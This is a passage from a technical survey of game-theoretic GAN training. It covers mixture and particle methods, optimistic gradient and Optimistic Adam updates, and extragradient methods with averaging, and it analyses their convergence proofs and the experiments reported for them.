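Oliehoek and colleagues proved that the algorithm stops at a resource-bounded equilibrium, because the game is finite and networks are never removed from the table. The strength of this guarantee depends on the training procedure, since one too weak to find any improvement would make the first pair of networks an equilibrium. The worst-case payoff can also worsen before the algorithm stops, because a new opponent may expose a weakness that earlier ones did not.

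They tested the method only on two-dimensional data with 9 or 16 Gaussian clusters, because they did not trust the available measures of image quality. The mixtures produced points in every cluster, while ordinary GANs missed some. For nine randomly placed clusters, the mixture's networks had 1,463 parameters in total, compared with 7,653 for the ordinary GAN. The mixture still did not completely fill every cluster. Lowering the generator's learning rate improved the coverage but produced more points outside the clusters.

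The researchers also trained new opponents to exploit each finished solution, which amounts to estimating its duality gap. The mixture's gap stayed near zero even against large opponents, while even small opponents could exploit the ordinary GAN. This is more direct evidence of an equilibrium than an Inception score, but only for small networks. The discriminators overfitted at first, so the researchers added random points from the area around the data to the training set and labelled them as fake.

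Aung, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DO-GAN*, applied the approach to image data. The table grows by one generator and one discriminator per round, so after 100 rounds it would hold about 100 networks for each player and 10,000 payoffs. One version prunes the networks with the lowest probabilities once the table exceeds a set size. Another trains a single network to retain what earlier ones learned. The pruning version reduced the FID of a Stacked GAN from 6.98 to 6.32, a modest gain for a method that trains repeatedly against mixtures. Pruning also violates a condition of Oliehoek and colleagues' proof, which assumes that no network is ever removed from the table. *Double Oracle Neural Architecture Search for Game Theoretic Deep Learning Models* (2024) later extended the framework to searching for network designs.

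### Mirror descent over distributions of networks

Hsieh, Liu and Cevher (2018), in *Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked with distributions over all parameter settings at once. Let P be the generator player's distribution and Q the discriminator player's. Their basic method, entropic mirror descent, is Freund and Schapire's multiplicative-weights rule with a density in place of a finite list of weights:

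Pₜ₊₁(θ) ∝ Pₜ(θ) exp(−η E_{φ∼Qₜ}[L(θ, φ)])
Qₜ₊₁(φ) ∝ Qₜ(φ) exp(η E_{θ∼Pₜ}[L(θ, φ)]).

The symbol ∝ means that the right side is rescaled to a total probability of 1.

After T rounds, with a suitable η, the payoff of the averaged distributions is within M√(D₀/T) of its equilibrium value. M bounds the size of the payoff's derivatives, and D₀ is the relative entropy (KL divergence) between the equilibrium and the starting distributions. A variant called mirror-prox, which makes a trial update before each real one, improves the rate to 1/T when the gradients are exact, but both methods have the rate 1/√T when the gradients are noisy. Unlike the Chekhov GAN theorem, this theorem holds for networks of any design.

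However, D₀ can be enormous. If the equilibrium mixes a few exact settings and the starting distribution has a density, D₀ is infinite. Spreading the equilibrium over small regions makes D₀ finite, but it then grows with the number of parameters. For a generator with a million parameters, each starting uniformly in a range of length 1, and an equilibrium confined to a region 0.01 wide in every direction, the generator's part of D₀ alone is 1,000,000 × ln 100, or about 4.6 million. Reducing the bound to 0.01M would then take about 46 billion rounds. A payoff close to its equilibrium value is also a weaker result than a small duality gap. On L = θφ, the pair (0, 1) has the equilibrium payoff of 0, but the generator could gain 1 by moving to θ = −1.

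No computer can store a density over a million parameters, so Hsieh and colleagues drew samples from it. Starting from a uniform distribution, Pₜ₊₁(θ) is proportional to exp(−h(θ)), where h is η times the sum of all past expected payoffs. Langevin dynamics samples from such a density by adding noise to gradient descent:

θ ← θ − γ∇h(θ) + √(2γ) ε ξ.

Here γ is the sampler's step size, ξ is a standard Gaussian vector and ε is the noise level, which equals 1 in the standard method. The samples approximate the right distribution after enough small steps. The number of steps needed is a serious problem with non-convex losses. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that convergence can then slow exponentially as the noise becomes weaker relative to the loss. In mirror descent, h keeps accumulating payoffs while the noise stays the same, so sampling is likely to get harder as training continues.

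Each round also requires evaluating samples from all earlier rounds, so total computation grows with T². To avoid this, Hsieh and colleagues replaced each distribution with a single averaged network and named the result Mirror-GAN. In the two-mode example, such an average would give the useless generator that always outputs 0.

Mirror-GAN's published settings take it even further from the theory. In round t the sampler takes (1 + 10⁻⁵)ᵗ steps, rounded down, which means just one step per round for about the first 69,000 rounds. With one step and the published averaging weight of 0.9, the pseudocode reduces to

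θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + 0.81 × (one noisy gradient step),

and φ follows the same rule. This is simultaneous gradient descent-ascent with a smaller step size and some noise. The noise level ε was 10⁻² on toy data, 10⁻³ on MNIST and 10⁻⁶ on photographs of bedrooms, and it decreased during training. In the bedroom runs, the optimiser RMSProp also rescaled the steps. At these settings, the algorithm barely explores a distribution of networks at all.

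The experiments ran for 100,000 iterations. On 25 Gaussian clusters, Mirror-GAN matched the positions and widths of the clusters better than Adam did, and plain gradient steps did poorly. On the bedroom images, Adam ended up producing noise, RMSProp gave reasonable but sometimes blurry pictures, and Hsieh and colleagues judged Mirror-GAN's pictures the best. They compared the pictures by eye and left out numerical scores, which they considered unreliable. The pictures may be better, but they are little evidence for mixed equilibria because the algorithm was so close to ordinary gradient training.

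### Moving particles

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues kept an actual mixture. Each player has n networks, which they treat as particles with a position (the network's parameters) and a weight. Both change at every step:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η Σⱼ vⱼ ∇_θ L(θᵢ, φⱼ)
wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(−η′ Σⱼ vⱼ L(θᵢ, φⱼ)), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1.

Here η′ is a separate step size for the weights, and the discriminators follow the same rules with the signs reversed. Updating only the weights is mirror descent on a fixed set of networks, which worked poorly in the paper's tests unless there were few parameters. A random starting set is unlikely to contain a good network. Updating only the positions can leave all the particles stuck at a point that is not an equilibrium. With both updates, gradients improve each network and the weights move probability from bad networks to better ones. This theory partly explains MIX+GAN,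 an earlier algorithm that also trains both positions and weights.

The convergence result holds for the average over time in the mean-field limit, where the number of particles goes to infinity. The corresponding algorithm returns the particles from every step, so it has the same storage problem as any true average of past generators. For a version with equal weights and Langevin noise, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that if the distributions converge, they converge to an approximate equilibrium, but did not prove that they converge. Less noise makes the approximation more accurate but may slow or prevent convergence.

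They tested both versions on synthetic games and used the weighted version to train mixtures of GANs on real data. They report that the mixtures found clusters in the data and still performed well. The clustering is a useful by-product of mixing, but it does not show that the method can compete with a single large GAN.

Later work concentrated on the missing convergence proofs. *Provably convergent quasistatic dynamics for mean-field two-player zero-sum games* (2022) removed the time average by keeping one player's distribution at its equilibrium response while the other player's distribution changes. In *An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium*, Wang and Chizat (2022) proved that their method converges exponentially fast to an exact equilibrium if it starts close enough and the equilibrium is not degenerate. They discuss applications to classifiers with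 two-layer networks, not to GANs.

Seo (2026), in *Local exponential stability of mean-field Langevin descent-ascent and associated particle system*, proved that the noisy version with equal weights converges exponentially fast when it starts close enough to the mixed equilibrium. With a finite number of particles, it stays close for a time that grows exponentially with their number. But Seo cites a counterexample by Mourrat and Pillaud-Vivien that shows it can fail to converge from some starting points, and *Oscillating solutions to the mean-field Langevin descent-ascent flow* (2026) describes solutions that oscillate even with infinitely many networks and added noise.

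## Optimistic gradient steps (2013 to 2020)

Optimistic gradient steps need only one generator and one discriminator, whereas training a mixture requires storing and evaluating many networks. The method changes only the update rule, using the previous gradient to predict the next one. It comes from online learning, where it makes average strategies converge to equilibrium faster. On bilinear games it also stops the last iterate from circling, which is why researchers tried it on GANs.

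### Forecasting the next loss

The regret bounds in the earlier sections hold against any opponent, including a hostile one. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2012), in *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences*, asked what a player can gain when the losses are partly predictable. Before each round, their player makes a forecast Mₜ₊₁ of the next gradient and treats it as if it had already arrived. With gₜ for the gradient in round t, optimistic FTRL is

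θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises (g₁ + … + gₜ + Mₜ₊₁)·θ + R(θ)/η.

The forecast can be any function of the past, such as the last gradient or the average of all gradients so far. For a close relative of this rule, optimistic mirror descent, they proved that regret is at most

B/η + (η/2) Σₜ ‖gₜ − Mₜ‖²,

where B is the difference between the largest and smallest values of R. The player therefore pays only for errors in the forecast. If every forecast is right, regret stays below a constant however long the game lasts. If the forecasts are useless, the bound with the best η is at most about twice the usual one.

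In a game, the opponent determines how predictable a player's losses are. When L = θφ, the generator's gradient is φ, so it changes only as much as the discriminator does. A regularised discriminator changes slowly, so the last gradient is a good forecast of the next. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, proved that when both players of a finite zero-sum game forecast in this way, their average strategies after T rounds form an ε-equilibrium with ε of order 1/T, compared with 1/√T for ordinary no-regret play. Their algorithm is essentially Freund and Schapire's multiplicative weights with the latest loss counted twice. A version with adaptive step sizes also protects a player whose opponent does not cooperate, but it worsens the 1/T rate by a factor of log T.

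The proof needs a stronger regret bound, which Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, stated in a general form. For optimistic FTRL with the last gradient as the forecast, it is

R1 ≤ B/η + η Σₜ ‖gₜ − gₜ₋₁‖² − (1/(4η)) Σₜ ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖².

The new part is the negative term, which lowers the bound whenever the player moves. On L = θφ, the generator's forecast errors are the discriminator's movements, and the reverse also holds. Adding the two players' bounds gives

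R1 + R2 ≤ 2B/η + (η − 1/(4η)) Σₜ [(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)² + (φₜ − φₜ₋₁)²].

At η = ½ the sum drops out, and total regret is at most 4B for every T. The averaging theorem then bounds the duality gap of the averages by 4B/T. If both players stay between −1 and 1, and R is half the squared distance from the starting point, then B is at most 2 and the gap is at most 8/T. This guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after 800 rounds, while the earlier bound for gradient descent-ascent required 160,000 rounds.

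Syrgkanis and colleagues extended the argument to games with many players, who may use different algorithms as long as each algorithm satisfies a bound of this form. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) extended the 1/T rate for averages to smooth convex-concave payoffs.

Random batches weaken the result considerably, because two consecutive gradients then differ even if neither player has moved. If the noise in each gradient has variance σ² and is independent between rounds, it adds 2σ² to the expected squared forecast error in every round. The sum of these squared errors then grows in proportion to T, and the bound on the gap returns to order 1/√T.

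### The update with coefficients 2η and −η

With the squared penalty R(θ) = θ²/2 and the last gradient as the forecast, Mₜ₊₁ = gₜ, optimistic FTRL has an explicit solution. Two consecutive choices are

θₜ₊₁ = −η(g₁ + … + gₜ₋₁ + 2gₜ)
θₜ = −η(g₁ + … + gₜ₋₂ + 2gₜ₋₁).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − 2ηgₜ + ηgₜ₋₁.

One of the two copies of gₜ is the ordinary gradient step and the other is the new forecast. The term +ηgₜ₋₁ cancels the old forecast. Gidel and colleagues note that Chiang and colleagues proposed the same scheme for online learning in 2012.

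Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, brought the rule to GANs and presented it at ICLR in 2018. Both players update simultaneously:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − 2η ∇_θ L(θₜ, φₜ) + η ∇_θ L(θₜ₋₁, φₜ₋₁)
φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + 2η ∇_φ L(θₜ, φₜ) − η ∇_φ L(θₜ₋₁, φₜ₋₁).

Each player stores one old gradient but computes only one new gradient per step, so a step takes nearly the same amount of computation as in gradient descent-ascent.

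### A Wasserstein GAN that learns a mean

Their first example is a Wasserstein GAN whose data come from a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean v and the identity as its covariance matrix. The generator adds θ to standard Gaussian noise, and the critic computes φ·x. The noise averages out, which leaves

L(θ, φ) = φ·(v − θ).

The only equilibrium is θ = v and φ = 0. The optimistic updates are

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + 2ηφₜ − ηφₜ₋₁
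φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + 2η(v − θₜ) − η(v − θₜ₋₁).

In simulations with v = (3, 4) and the critic's weights clipped at 10, gradient descent-ascent ended in a cycle around v, while the optimistic version converged to v. With random batches of 50 or 200 samples, the optimistic version still ended close to v. Momentum, a gradient penalty and extra critic steps each shrank the cycle of gradient descent-ascent but did not remove it. Extra critic steps shrank it most. The comparison with the gradient penalty is not a fair test of the step rule, because the penalty removes the equilibrium at φ = 0, as it did in the small game of Mescheder and colleagues.

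Like the small Wasserstein GAN of Gidel and colleagues, each coordinate of this game reduces to L = θφ, where we can calculate exactly how fast optimistic steps converge. The generator's update there is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηφₜ − η(φₜ − φₜ₋₁).

In the previous step φ rose by about ηθₜ, so the last term is about −η²θₜ, which pulls θ slightly towards zero. The discriminator's update pulls φ towards zero in the same way. An ordinary simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance by 1 + η², and the two pulls together reduce that factor to about 1 − η².

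For the exact factor, write both players as one complex number, w = θ + iφ. The two updates become

wₜ₊₁ = (1 + 2iη)wₜ − iηwₜ₋₁.

A solution of the form wₜ = rᵗ must satisfy r² − (1 + 2iη)r + iη = 0, which has the roots

r = [1 + 2iη ± √(1 − 4η²)]/2.

For η below ½, the larger root governs the long run. Its squared size, the factor by which each step eventually multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, is

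(1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2.

At η = 0.1 the factor is about 0.9899, so about 0.36 of the squared distance remains after 100 steps and 0.00004 after 1,000. Ordinary simultaneous steps would multiply the squared distance by 2.7 over 100 steps and by 21,000 over 1,000. The long-run factor reaches its minimum of ½ at η = ½. Above η = 1/√3, about 0.58, the optimistic players diverge too.

The table shows a run at η = ½ from (1, 0), with the first forecast equal to the gradient at the start.

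| Step | Optimistic (θ, φ) | Squared distance | Squared distance with ordinary simultaneous steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0.5, 1) | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 4 | (−0.75, 0.5) | 0.81 | 2.44 |
| 6 | (−0.375, −0.5) | 0.39 | 3.81 |
| 8 | (0.3125, −0.25) | 0.16 | 5.96 |

### What the theorems prove

Daskalakis and colleagues proved a theorem about the last iterate for the payoff L = θᵀAφ, where A is any matrix and both players' parameters are unbounded. It measures the distance from equilibrium by

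Δₜ = ‖Aᵀθₜ‖² + ‖Aφₜ‖²,

which is zero exactly at the equilibria. The largest singular value of A must be at most 1, which rescaling the payoff can always ensure. Let γ be 1/σ², where σ is the smallest non-zero singular value. The starting points θ₀ and φ₀ must lie in the column spaces of A and Aᵀ, and the players set θ₋₁ = 2θ₀ and φ₋₁ = 2φ₀, so that the first step changes nothing. If η is a small enough constant below 1/(3γ²), then Δ₁ = Δ₀, Δ₂ ≤ (1 + η)²Δ₀, and for every t ≥ 3

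Δₜ ≤ (1 − η²/γ²)Δₜ₋₁ + 16η³Δ₀.

In each round, the bound on the squared distance shrinks by a constant factor but also grows by a constant amount, and the two balance at 16ηγ²Δ₀. With a fixed step size, the theorem therefore proves only that the players get within a distance of order √η γ√Δ₀ of the equilibrium set. On L = θφ, where γ = 1, a step size of 0.01 guarantees a final squared distance of at most about 16% of the initial one. At η = 0.1 the bound is 160%, so it does not guarantee progress, although the calculation above shows that the players converge to the equilibrium. An extension of the theorem allows terms linear in θ or φ alone, so it covers the GAN that learns a mean.

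Liang and Stokes (2018), in *Interaction Matters*, proved full convergence for games in which A is square and has full rank. They calculated that the earlier theorem needs η of order ε² and roughly ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε) steps to get within ε of equilibrium. In their own theorem the step size does not depend on ε. With κ for the squared ratio of A's largest to its smallest singular value, η = 1/(2√2 σ_max), and the first two positions no farther than r from equilibrium, it is enough to take

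16κ log(4√2 r/ε) steps.

Convergence is linear, so each further digit of accuracy takes the same number of steps. On L = θφ with r = 1, the formula guarantees a distance of at most 0.01 after 102 steps. If A also has a direction ten times weaker than its strongest, κ is 100 and the number of steps rises to about 10,000. The proof contains the factor (1 + √(1 − 4η²))/2, with η multiplied by each singular value in turn.

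Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, proved the same kind of linear rate by comparing optimistic steps with an older algorithm, the proximal point method. Its generator update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇_θ L(θₜ₊₁, φₜ₊₁),

with the gradient taken at the point where the step will end. On L = θφ, this multiplies the squared distance by 1/(1 + η²), the exact inverse of the growth under ordinary simultaneous steps. The players usually cannot compute this gradient without solving an equation in every round. But if the gradient changes by the same amount in two consecutive steps, then gₜ₊₁ = 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁, and the proximal point step becomes the optimistic step. At η = 0.1 the proximal point method leaves 0.37 of the squared distance after 100 steps, almost the same as the 0.36 for optimistic steps.

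Mokhtari and colleagues also showed that the coefficients need not be exactly 2η and −η. With the update

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (α + β)gₜ + βgₜ₋₁,

they proved linear convergence when β is slightly smaller than α, by at most a constant times α². In the smallest game the margin is wider. For small steps on L = θφ, the squared distance changes by a factor of about 1 + α² − 2αβ, so it shrinks whenever β is more than half of α.

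All three proofs assume exact gradients and players with unbounded parameters. Mertikopoulos and colleagues used an extragradient version of the method to prove convergence of the last iterate beyond bilinear games.

### Optimistic Adam

Most people train image GANs with Adam rather than with plain gradient steps, so Daskalakis and colleagues combined Adam with optimism. Starting from t = 1, each iteration of Optimistic Adam updates the generator as follows:

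1. Estimate the gradient gₜ on a random batch.
2. Update a running average of the gradients: mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ.
3. Update a running average of the squared gradients, separately for each parameter: vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ².
4. Correct both averages for having started at zero: m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ).
5. Take the optimistic step: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − 2η m̂ₜ/√(v̂ₜ + ε) + η m̂ₜ₋₁/√(v̂ₜ₋₁ + ε).

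The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The discriminator's update has the same form, but uses its own gradient and reverses the signs in the last line. Ordinary Adam has the same first four lines and ends with θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ/√(v̂ₜ + ε).

The forecast in Optimistic Adam is the previous averaged and rescaled gradient, not the previous gradient itself, and this matters at the published setting for images, β₁ = 0.5. The second line is then mₜ = ½mₜ₋₁ + ½gₜ, which rearranges to

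2mₜ − mₜ₋₁ = gₜ.

After the first few iterations, the correction of m in the fourth line has almost no effect, and v̂ normally changes little between steps. The fifth line is then close to θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ/√(v̂ₜ + ε), which is Adam without gradient averaging. At this setting, the optimistic term mostly cancels Adam's momentum and leaves hardly any forecast of the opponent.

On L = θφ without the rescaling by v̂, optimistic Adam with β₁ = 0.5 would increase the squared distance by a factor of 1 + η² per step, as ordinary simultaneous steps do. Without optimism, the factor would be about 1 + 3η², because the averaged gradient reflects an outdated position of the opponent. For small steps, the optimistic version converges in this game only if β₁ is below ⅓. Optimistic Adam may still train GANs better than Adam at β₁ = 0.5, but the convergence theorems would not explain why.

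### The DNA experiment

Daskalakis and colleagues wanted a test with a known true distribution, so they generated 40,000 DNA sequences, each six nucleotides long, from a position weight matrix, a table that gives the probability of each of the four nucleotides at each position. Biologists use such tables to describe, for example, the DNA sequences that a particular protein binds to. There are only 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences, so the KL divergence between the generated samples and the true distribution is easy to estimate.

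The researchers trained Wasserstein GANs with small convolutional networks, holding out 10% of the sequences. The ordinary methods were plain gradient steps, gradient steps with momentum, Nesterov momentum, and Adagrad, which adapts the step size. The optimistic methods forecast the next gradient using the last gradient, the average of all past gradients, or an average that gives recent gradients more weight. The critic took one or five steps per generator step. For every combination of optimiser and learning rate, the researchers trained 50 independent models and compared the resulting KL divergences.

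The comparison depends on when training stops, so the paper makes it in two ways. With the iteration and learning rate that gave the lowest critic loss on the held-out data, optimistic gradient steps had a lower KL divergence than the ordinary gradient methods. With the model from the last epoch, Optimistic Adam did best. In both comparisons, optimistic gradient steps worked better with one critic step per generator step than with five.

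This is fairly strong evidence for optimism on a small problem. With fifty runs per setting, a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the result, and the versions without Adam include a real forecast. However, the distribution is very simple because the nucleotide at each position does not depend on the others.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Daskalakis and colleagues also trained a WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10 images, using the learning rate (0.0001), Adam parameters (β₁ = 0.5, β₂ = 0.9) and penalty weight from Gulrajani and colleagues. They compared Adam and Optimistic Adam, each with one and with five critic steps per generator step. Optimistic Adam with one critic step had the highest Inception scores and reached high scores after few epochs. Adam did poorly with one critic step and better with five.

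In an appendix, Daskalakis and colleagues repeat the comparison between the two best methods, Optimistic Adam with one critic step and Adam with five, using 35 runs of 30 epochs for each. They plot score curves with intervals from the 10th to the 90th percentile and conclude that Optimistic Adam outperforms Adam. With this many runs, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The settings should not have put Adam with five steps at a disadvantage either, since Gulrajani and colleagues had used them for that method.

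But the two methods differ in more than optimism. If an epoch is one pass of the real images through the critic, a generator updated after every critic step gets five times as many updates in 30 epochs as one updated after every five. Because β₁ was 0.5, Optimistic Adam was also close to Adam without momentum. The experiment did not include Adam with β₁ = 0 and one critic step, which would have shown whether removing momentum was enough.

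Liang and Stokes compared optimistic gradient steps without Adam to other modified updates on two small problems, using a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty and 16 random seeds. The other updates included consensus optimisation, which penalises large gradients of either player. Consensus optimisation did better than the others at learning the covariance of a Gaussian, but had no advantage on a ring of eight Gaussian clusters. All these methods converge exponentially on bilinear games, so that property did not predict which would work best on a given GAN.

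### Why one discriminator step suits optimism

Daskalakis and colleagues expected optimism to work best when the discriminator takes one step per generator step, because the generator's forecast is then more accurate. On L = θφ with η = 0.1 and θ = 1, one ordinary discriminator step changes the generator's gradient φ by 0.1, while five change it by 0.5. The forecast error is then five times as large, and its square, which appears in the regret bound, is 25 times as large.

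Predicting the next gradient also helps the discriminator less. In four of its five steps, the generator is the same as in the step before, so in this game the discriminator's gradient doesn't change. The difference between successive gradients, which provides the pull towards equilibrium, is then zero. Only the step after a generator update includes that pull.

The DNA and CIFAR-10 results are both consistent with this explanation, but the CIFAR-10 results support it only weakly because the forecast is almost absent at β₁ = 0.5. Taking a single critic step also conflicts with Arjovsky and colleagues' advice to keep a Wasserstein critic close to its optimum. Extra critic steps bring it closer, but they make the generator's next gradient harder to predict.

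## Extragradient steps and averaging (2018 to 2021)

The extragradient method uses a trial step to compute the next gradient, which optimistic methods estimate from the last one. Both players take a trial step, compute their gradients at the point they reach, then return to where they started and take the real step with those gradients. Korpelevich published the method in 1976, and in 2018 Gidel and colleagues and Mertikopoulos and colleagues applied it to GAN training. Both groups worked with variational inequalities, which describe a game by its players' gradients.

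### Variational inequalities and monotone operators

Write ω for the pair (θ, φ) and put both gradients into one vector:

F(ω) = (∇_θ L(θ, φ), −∇_φ L(θ, φ)).

The minus sign turns the discriminator's ascent into descent, so simultaneous gradient descent-ascent becomes ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − ηF(ωₜ). At every point, −F gives the direction in which the players move next. F is called an operator because it assigns a vector to every point.

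With unbounded parameters, the players stop where F(ω*) = 0. If the parameters must stay in a convex set Ω, as with clipped weights, the players can also stop at its edge. A variational inequality covers both cases:

F(ω*)·(ω − ω*) ≥ 0 for every ω in Ω.

This means no small allowed move helps either player. For example, if a single player minimises f(θ) = θ for θ between 0 and 1, F is 1 everywhere and the solution is θ* = 0, because θ − 0 is never negative. Every pure equilibrium of a GAN satisfies the inequality, but other points where the gradients are zero can satisfy it too.

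The framework also covers GANs that are not zero-sum games, such as those trained with the non-saturating loss or WGAN-GP, because each player's part of F is the gradient of its own loss.

Most convergence theorems require F to be monotone:

(F(ω) − F(ω′))·(ω − ω′) ≥ 0 for all ω and ω′.

For a single variable, this means F never decreases, like the slope of a convex function. A convex-concave payoff gives a monotone F, and the arrow −F then never points away from an equilibrium. A strongly monotone F satisfies the inequality with μ‖ω − ω′‖² on the right side, for some μ > 0, so at every other point the arrow points at least partly towards the equilibrium.

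For L = θφ, F is (φ, −θ) and the left side is zero for every pair of points, so the game satisfies the monotonicity condition only with equality. F is always perpendicular to the direction of the equilibrium, which is why gradient steps circle the equilibrium.

### The extragradient step

In this notation, the trial step and the real step are

ωₜ₊½ = ωₜ − ηF(ωₜ)
ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − ηF(ωₜ₊½).

On L = θφ, the trial point is (θₜ − ηφₜ, φₜ + ηθₜ), so the real step gives

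θₜ₊₁ = (1 − η²)θₜ − ηφₜ
φₜ₊₁ = (1 − η²)φₜ + ηθₜ.

When we square both lines and add them, the mixed terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴,

which is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1. For example, take η = ½ and start at (1, 0). An ordinary simultaneous step would end at (1, 0.5), where the squared distance is 1.25. Extragradient uses that point only as a trial, and its real step ends at (0.75, 0.5), where the squared distance is 0.8125.

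At η = 0.1, each extragradient step multiplies the squared distance by 0.9901, leaving 0.37 of it after 100 steps. The proximal point method, which extragradient approximates, gives almost the same result. Extragradient's factor is smallest, 0.75, at η = 0.71. Optimistic steps converge faster for the same amount of computation, because their best long-run factor is 0.5 and each step needs one gradient per player, while an extragradient step needs two. Extragradient works with larger steps, up to η = 1, compared with about 0.58 for optimistic steps.

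Gidel and colleagues removed the extra gradient with a method they called extrapolation from the past. Its trial step reuses the gradient from the previous trial point:

ωₜ₊½ = ωₜ − ηF(ωₜ₋½)
ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − ηF(ωₜ₊½).

Without constraints, this is the optimistic step in another form. The previous real step was ωₜ = ωₜ₋₁ − ηF(ωₜ₋½), and the previous trial step gives ωₜ₋₁ = ωₜ₋½ + ηF(ωₜ₋₃⁄₂). Substituting both into the first line leaves

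ωₜ₊½ = ωₜ₋½ − 2ηF(ωₜ₋½) + ηF(ωₜ₋₃⁄₂).

The trial points therefore follow the optimistic rule exactly, with coefficients 2η and −η. If the players are constrained, each step also moves them back into the allowed set, so the two methods can differ.

### What monotonicity guarantees

Gidel and colleagues proved that extrapolation from the past converges linearly when F is μ-strongly monotone. Let ℓ be a Lipschitz constant for F, meaning that F changes between any two points by at most ℓ times the distance between them. With step size η = 1/(4ℓ), the squared distance from equilibrium after t steps is at most (1 − μ/(4ℓ))ᵗ times its initial value. On L = θφ, μ is zero, so this bound does not shrink with t, although the separate analysis of optimistic steps shows that the method converges there.

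The bound given earlier for simultaneous steps with noisy gradients, D²/(2ηT) + η(M² + σ²)/2, has counterparts for the two newer methods. They also require a monotone F and a bounded parameter set, whose diameter is D. For a zero-sum game and a small enough η, the expected duality gap of the averaged trial points is at most

- D²/(ηT) + 7ησ²/2 for extragradient steps
- D²/(ηT) + 13ησ²/2 for extrapolation from the past.

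These bounds depend on the noise σ but not on M, the size of the gradients, which helps when the gradients are much larger than their noise. With D = 1, M = 10, σ = 1 and the best η for a long run, the bound is about 10/√T for simultaneous steps, 3.7/√T for extragradient and 5.1/√T for extrapolation from the past. But an extragradient step computes two gradients, so its bound for N gradient computations per player is 5.3/√N, nearly the same as the 5.1/√N for extrapolation from the past.

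### ExtraAdam on CIFAR-10

To train image GANs, Gidel and colleagues combined extragradient with Adam. ExtraAdam updates Adam's running averages twice per iteration, first with the gradient at the starting point and then with the gradient at the trial point. The trial step and the final update both begin from the starting point. They gave no convergence proof for the method. A variant, PastExtraAdam, reduces computation by reusing the previous trial gradient, and differs from Optimistic Adam only in how it updates the running averages.

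They tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with a DCGAN that used the Wasserstein payoff and weight clipping, and with a residual network that used the WGAN-GP loss. They tuned the learning rates for every method and trained for 500,000 generator updates with five random seeds. The table gives the best Inception scores, with the spread after each ±. "Uniform average" means the plain average of all parameter settings visited in training.

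| Method | WGAN, no averaging | WGAN-GP, no averaging | WGAN-GP, uniform average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous Adam | 6.05 ± 0.12 | 7.51 ± 0.17 | 7.68 ± 0.43 |
| Alternating Adam, five critic steps | 5.45 ± 0.08 | 7.57 ± 0.02 | 8.01 ± 0.05 |
| ExtraAdam | 6.38 ± 0.09 | 7.90 ± 0.11 | 8.47 ± 0.10 |
| PastExtraAdam | 5.98 ± 0.15 | 7.84 ± 0.06 | 8.01 ± 0.09 |
| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 ± 0.10 | 7.98 ± 0.08 | 8.18 ± 0.09 |

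On WGAN-GP, the extragradient step raised the score of simultaneous Adam from 7.51 to 7.90. Averaging then added more than the step had, raising the score to 8.47. Without averaging, Optimistic Adam did about as well as ExtraAdam while computing half as many gradients.

The weight-clipped WGAN is closer to the theory because it is a true zero-sum game with bounded critic weights. ExtraAdam was also the best method there, but Optimistic Adam scored 5.74, below simultaneous Adam's 6.05. If the spreads are standard deviations, Optimistic Adam's shortfall and ExtraAdam's gain on WGAN-GP are each about four standard errors, so it is hard to accept the gain as real and dismiss the shortfall as chance. All these runs used Adam with β₁ = 0.5, which leaves hardly any forecast in Optimistic Adam.

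A third test used the DCGAN with the WGAN-GP loss. Alternating Adam with five critic steps and averaging got the best score, 6.51, while ExtraAdam with averaging scored 6.35.

ExtraAdam computes four gradients per generator update, two for each player, compared with two for simultaneous Adam and six for alternating Adam with five critic steps. Over 500,000 generator updates, it therefore used about twice the computation of simultaneous Adam. On the DCGAN with the WGAN-GP loss, it still improved faster than both Adam baselines when measured by running time, and its scores depended less on the learning rate.

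### What averaging contributed

A uniform average weights every network in a run equally, while an exponential moving average gives more weight to recent ones. After every update, the exponential moving average replaces the stored average ω̄ with βω̄ + (1 − β)ω. With β = 0.9999, as in the WGAN-GP runs, most of the weight falls on about the last 10,000 updates. Gidel and colleagues measured the FID of the same WGAN-GP models with both kinds of average.

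| Method | No averaging | Uniform average | Moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous Adam | 23.74 ± 2.79 | 26.29 ± 5.56 | 21.89 ± 2.51 |
| Alternating Adam, five critic steps | 21.65 ± 0.66 | 19.91 ± 0.43 | 20.69 ± 0.37 |
| ExtraAdam | 19.42 ± 0.15 | 18.13 ± 0.51 | 16.78 ± 0.21 |
| PastExtraAdam | 19.95 ± 0.38 | 22.45 ± 0.93 | 17.85 ± 0.40 |
| Optimistic Adam | 18.88 ± 0.55 | 21.23 ± 1.19 | 16.91 ± 0.32 |

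The moving average improved the FID of all five methods. The uniform average raised all five Inception scores but worsened the FID of three methods. Gidel and colleagues noticed that uniform averaging made the images blurrier and suggested that FID penalises blur more heavily than the Inception score does.

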